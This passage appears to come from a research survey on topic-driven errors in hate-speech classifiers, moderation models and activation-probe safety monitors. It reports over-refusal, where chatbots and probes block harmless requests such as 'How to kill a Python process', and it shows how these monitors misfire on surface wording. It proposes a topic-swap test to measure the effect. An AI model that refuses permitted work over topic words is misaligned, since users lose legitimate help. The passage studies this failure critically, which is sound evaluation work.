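Some of these differences are defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity, so threats against the two may not mean quite the same thing. Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", and this distinction does not justify that error.

Adding HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not significantly reduce the gap for women. But it raised Hy4's excess misses for immigrants, whom the definition does not list, from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its responses cited their absence from the list. A written definition can therefore change what a model flags without making it apply the same standard to every group.

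False alarms were less of a problem. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. Most of the wrongly flagged sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. By comparison, five of Balkır and colleagues' six BERT classifiers flagged at least 78 percent of the harmless sentences about Muslims. The newer models look far better, but HateCheck has been public since 2021 and may be in their training data.

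### Models built for moderation

Many companies use a dedicated moderation model to screen users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) gives OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard as examples. Both sort text into fixed categories such as hate speech and self-harm. Unlike a zero-shot model, they are trained on labelled data for this task, so they can learn that data's associations between topics and labels.

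Some moderation categories are themselves topics. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined sentences that none of four filters for pre-training data had flagged. Of those that the moderation model Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe, 22.8 percent fell under "Politically Sensitive Topics". Removing political words from these sentences should change the classification, so fewer flags after removal would not reveal an error. The drop would matter only if a platform treated the flag as a finding of abuse. The same audit compared three moderation models with a keyword blocklist and found kappas between 0.25 and 0.50. Some agreement is expected because many blocked words occur in harmful text, but such blocklists also catch harmless uses of identity terms.

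Older detectors still make that mistake. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested detectors on text generated by language models. Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hate speech and wrongly flagged 508 others. The problem did not appear when the researchers reran the analysis on the original study's results, so it may depend on the newer texts or their labels.

General models given a specific rule can also apply broader habits instead. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) describes models that blocked requests merely for mentioning a harmful procedure, and others that flagged inoffensive text about events. Asking models to reason first does not reliably fix this. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) compared moderation models built on the same base and found that writing out reasoning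 before the verdict did not improve accuracy. Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

A chatbot over-refuses when it declines a harmless request because the request resembles a harmful one, much like a classifier raising a topic-driven false alarm. A standard example from XSTest, a test set of such requests, is "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. OR-Bench is a larger test of the same kind.

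Some of the most detailed evidence on this confusion comes from activation probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a model holds and later turned them into safety monitors that need little compute. A developer who blocks every request that a probe flags also refuses the harmless requests it flags by mistake.

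Probes can score well on standard tests. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99, 83 and 84 on three benchmarks for probes that use Llama-3.1-8B's activations. But in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on XSTest flagged 29 to 42 percent of OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but are not. The researchers used the default threshold. A higher one would have flagged fewer harmless requests but missed more harmful ones.

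In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what probes respond to. They used GPT-4o to change the subject of requests in whole harmful datasets while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had correctly classified 99.5 percent of one dataset and its harmless counterpart, but it recognised only 20.6 percent of the altered requests as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased the altered requests, the probe recognised 96.0 percent as harmless.

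The probe had evidently learned how the harmful requests in its training data were phrased. A topic-word test alone would not have revealed this, because most classifications stayed the same without the dangerous subject. Vocabulary also mattered, since the probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of XSTest's harmless requests. The cause resembles the one in abuse datasets. Wang and colleagues took the harmful and harmless requests from separate collections, so any difference between the collections could predict the label.

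### Same topic, different request

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) instead held the topic nearly constant, using 70 pairs of requests. Each pair contains a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same subject, such as deploying malware and analysing it for an authorised investigation. Schwarz trained probes for five models on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, set each threshold to catch about 95 percent of the harmful ones, and applied the probes to the pairs. For comparison, Schwarz also used two classifiers based only on words or strings of characters.

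| Measure | Activation probes | Text-only classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary requests | 0.996 to 0.999 | 0.976 to 0.987 |
| AUC, same-topic pairs | 0.701 to 0.860 | 0.535 to 0.567 |
| Harmful requests in the pairs caught | 94 to 100% | 73 to 79% |
| Harmless requests in the pairs blocked | 69 to 99% | 66 to 80% |
| AUC on the pairs after training on other pairs | 0.980 to 0.995 | 0.954 to 0.955 |

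The probes gave the harmful request the higher score in 83 to 93 percent of pairs, so they used more than the topic. But scores also vary between topics, which can make a single threshold fail. Suppose the harmful and harmless malware requests score 9 and 8, and the harmful and harmless requests about locks score 6 and 5. A threshold of 5.5 catches both harmful requests but also blocks the harmless malware analysis. A threshold of 8.5 passes both harmless requests but misses the harmful one about locks.

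The figures in the last row come from new probes trained on same-topic pairs, not from the original probes with a different threshold. This training largely solved the problem for the three models that Schwarz tested this way, which suggests that it came more from the training data than from a lack of information in the activations. But the text-only classifiers improved even more and became almost as accurate as the probes, so the pairs may contain wording that gives away the answer. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz selected and labelled them by hand.

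The probes in this study blocked at most 1.2 percent of XSTest's harmless requests, far fewer than Wang and colleagues' probes did. The probes in the two studies read different layers, and their thresholds were set differently. A good result on XSTest evidently does not guarantee a good result on other harmless requests about dangerous subjects.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) found that asking the model to classify a request before the probe reads its activations helped a little, raising AUC by up to about 4 points on datasets left out of the probe's training. Asking the model to sort requests into "A" and "B", without saying what the letters meant, worked about as well as naming the classes "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

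Individual errors also suggest that probes respond to surface wording. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) shows probes flagging harmless discussion of strategy in a game. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), the words that most strongly activate probes for particular harms include "say", "top" and "stopped".

### A removal test without retraining

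A word-removal test needs some changes when nobody retrains the model. A zero-shot model cannot adapt to gaps in the text as a retrained classifier can, so it is better to replace the topic than to delete it:

1. Collect abusive and harmless posts, preferably written after the model's training data ends.
2. Rewrite each post about another subject so that its label stays the same, and have people check the result.
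3. Run both versions with the same prompt, definition and settings.
4. As a control, reword the original posts without changing their subject.
5. Count changes of verdict in each direction, separately for abusive and harmless posts.

A language model can do the rewriting, as in *UNMASK*. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tried two ways of swapping the names of social groups. The language model either chose the replacement freely or picked it from a fixed list. A list makes it easier to compare particular subjects, while a free choice may fit the sentence better.

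Suppose a researcher has 200 harmless posts about football and rewrites them to be about cooking:

| | Cooking version flagged | Cooking version passed |
|---|---|---|
| Football version flagged | 10 | 20 |
| Football version passed | 2 | 168 |

The verdict changes for 22 posts, or 11 percent. If rewording a post without changing its subject alters 4 percent of verdicts, some of the 22 changes are probably due to instability. But in 20 of the 22, the model flags only the football version, and the false-alarm rate rises from 6 to 15 percent. F1 could hide this effect, because a model that flags football posts more readily will also catch more of the abusive ones.

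In a few-shot prompt, the examples contain topic words too. The researcher can change the topic only in the posts being classified, which resembles altering only the test set of a trained classifier, or in the examples as well, which is closer to retraining. Running the test without examples helps locate the source of any bias. If the model flags harmless football posts only when the prompt contains abusive football posts, the link between football and abuse comes from the prompt. If it flags them without examples, the link must come from its earlier training or the instructions.
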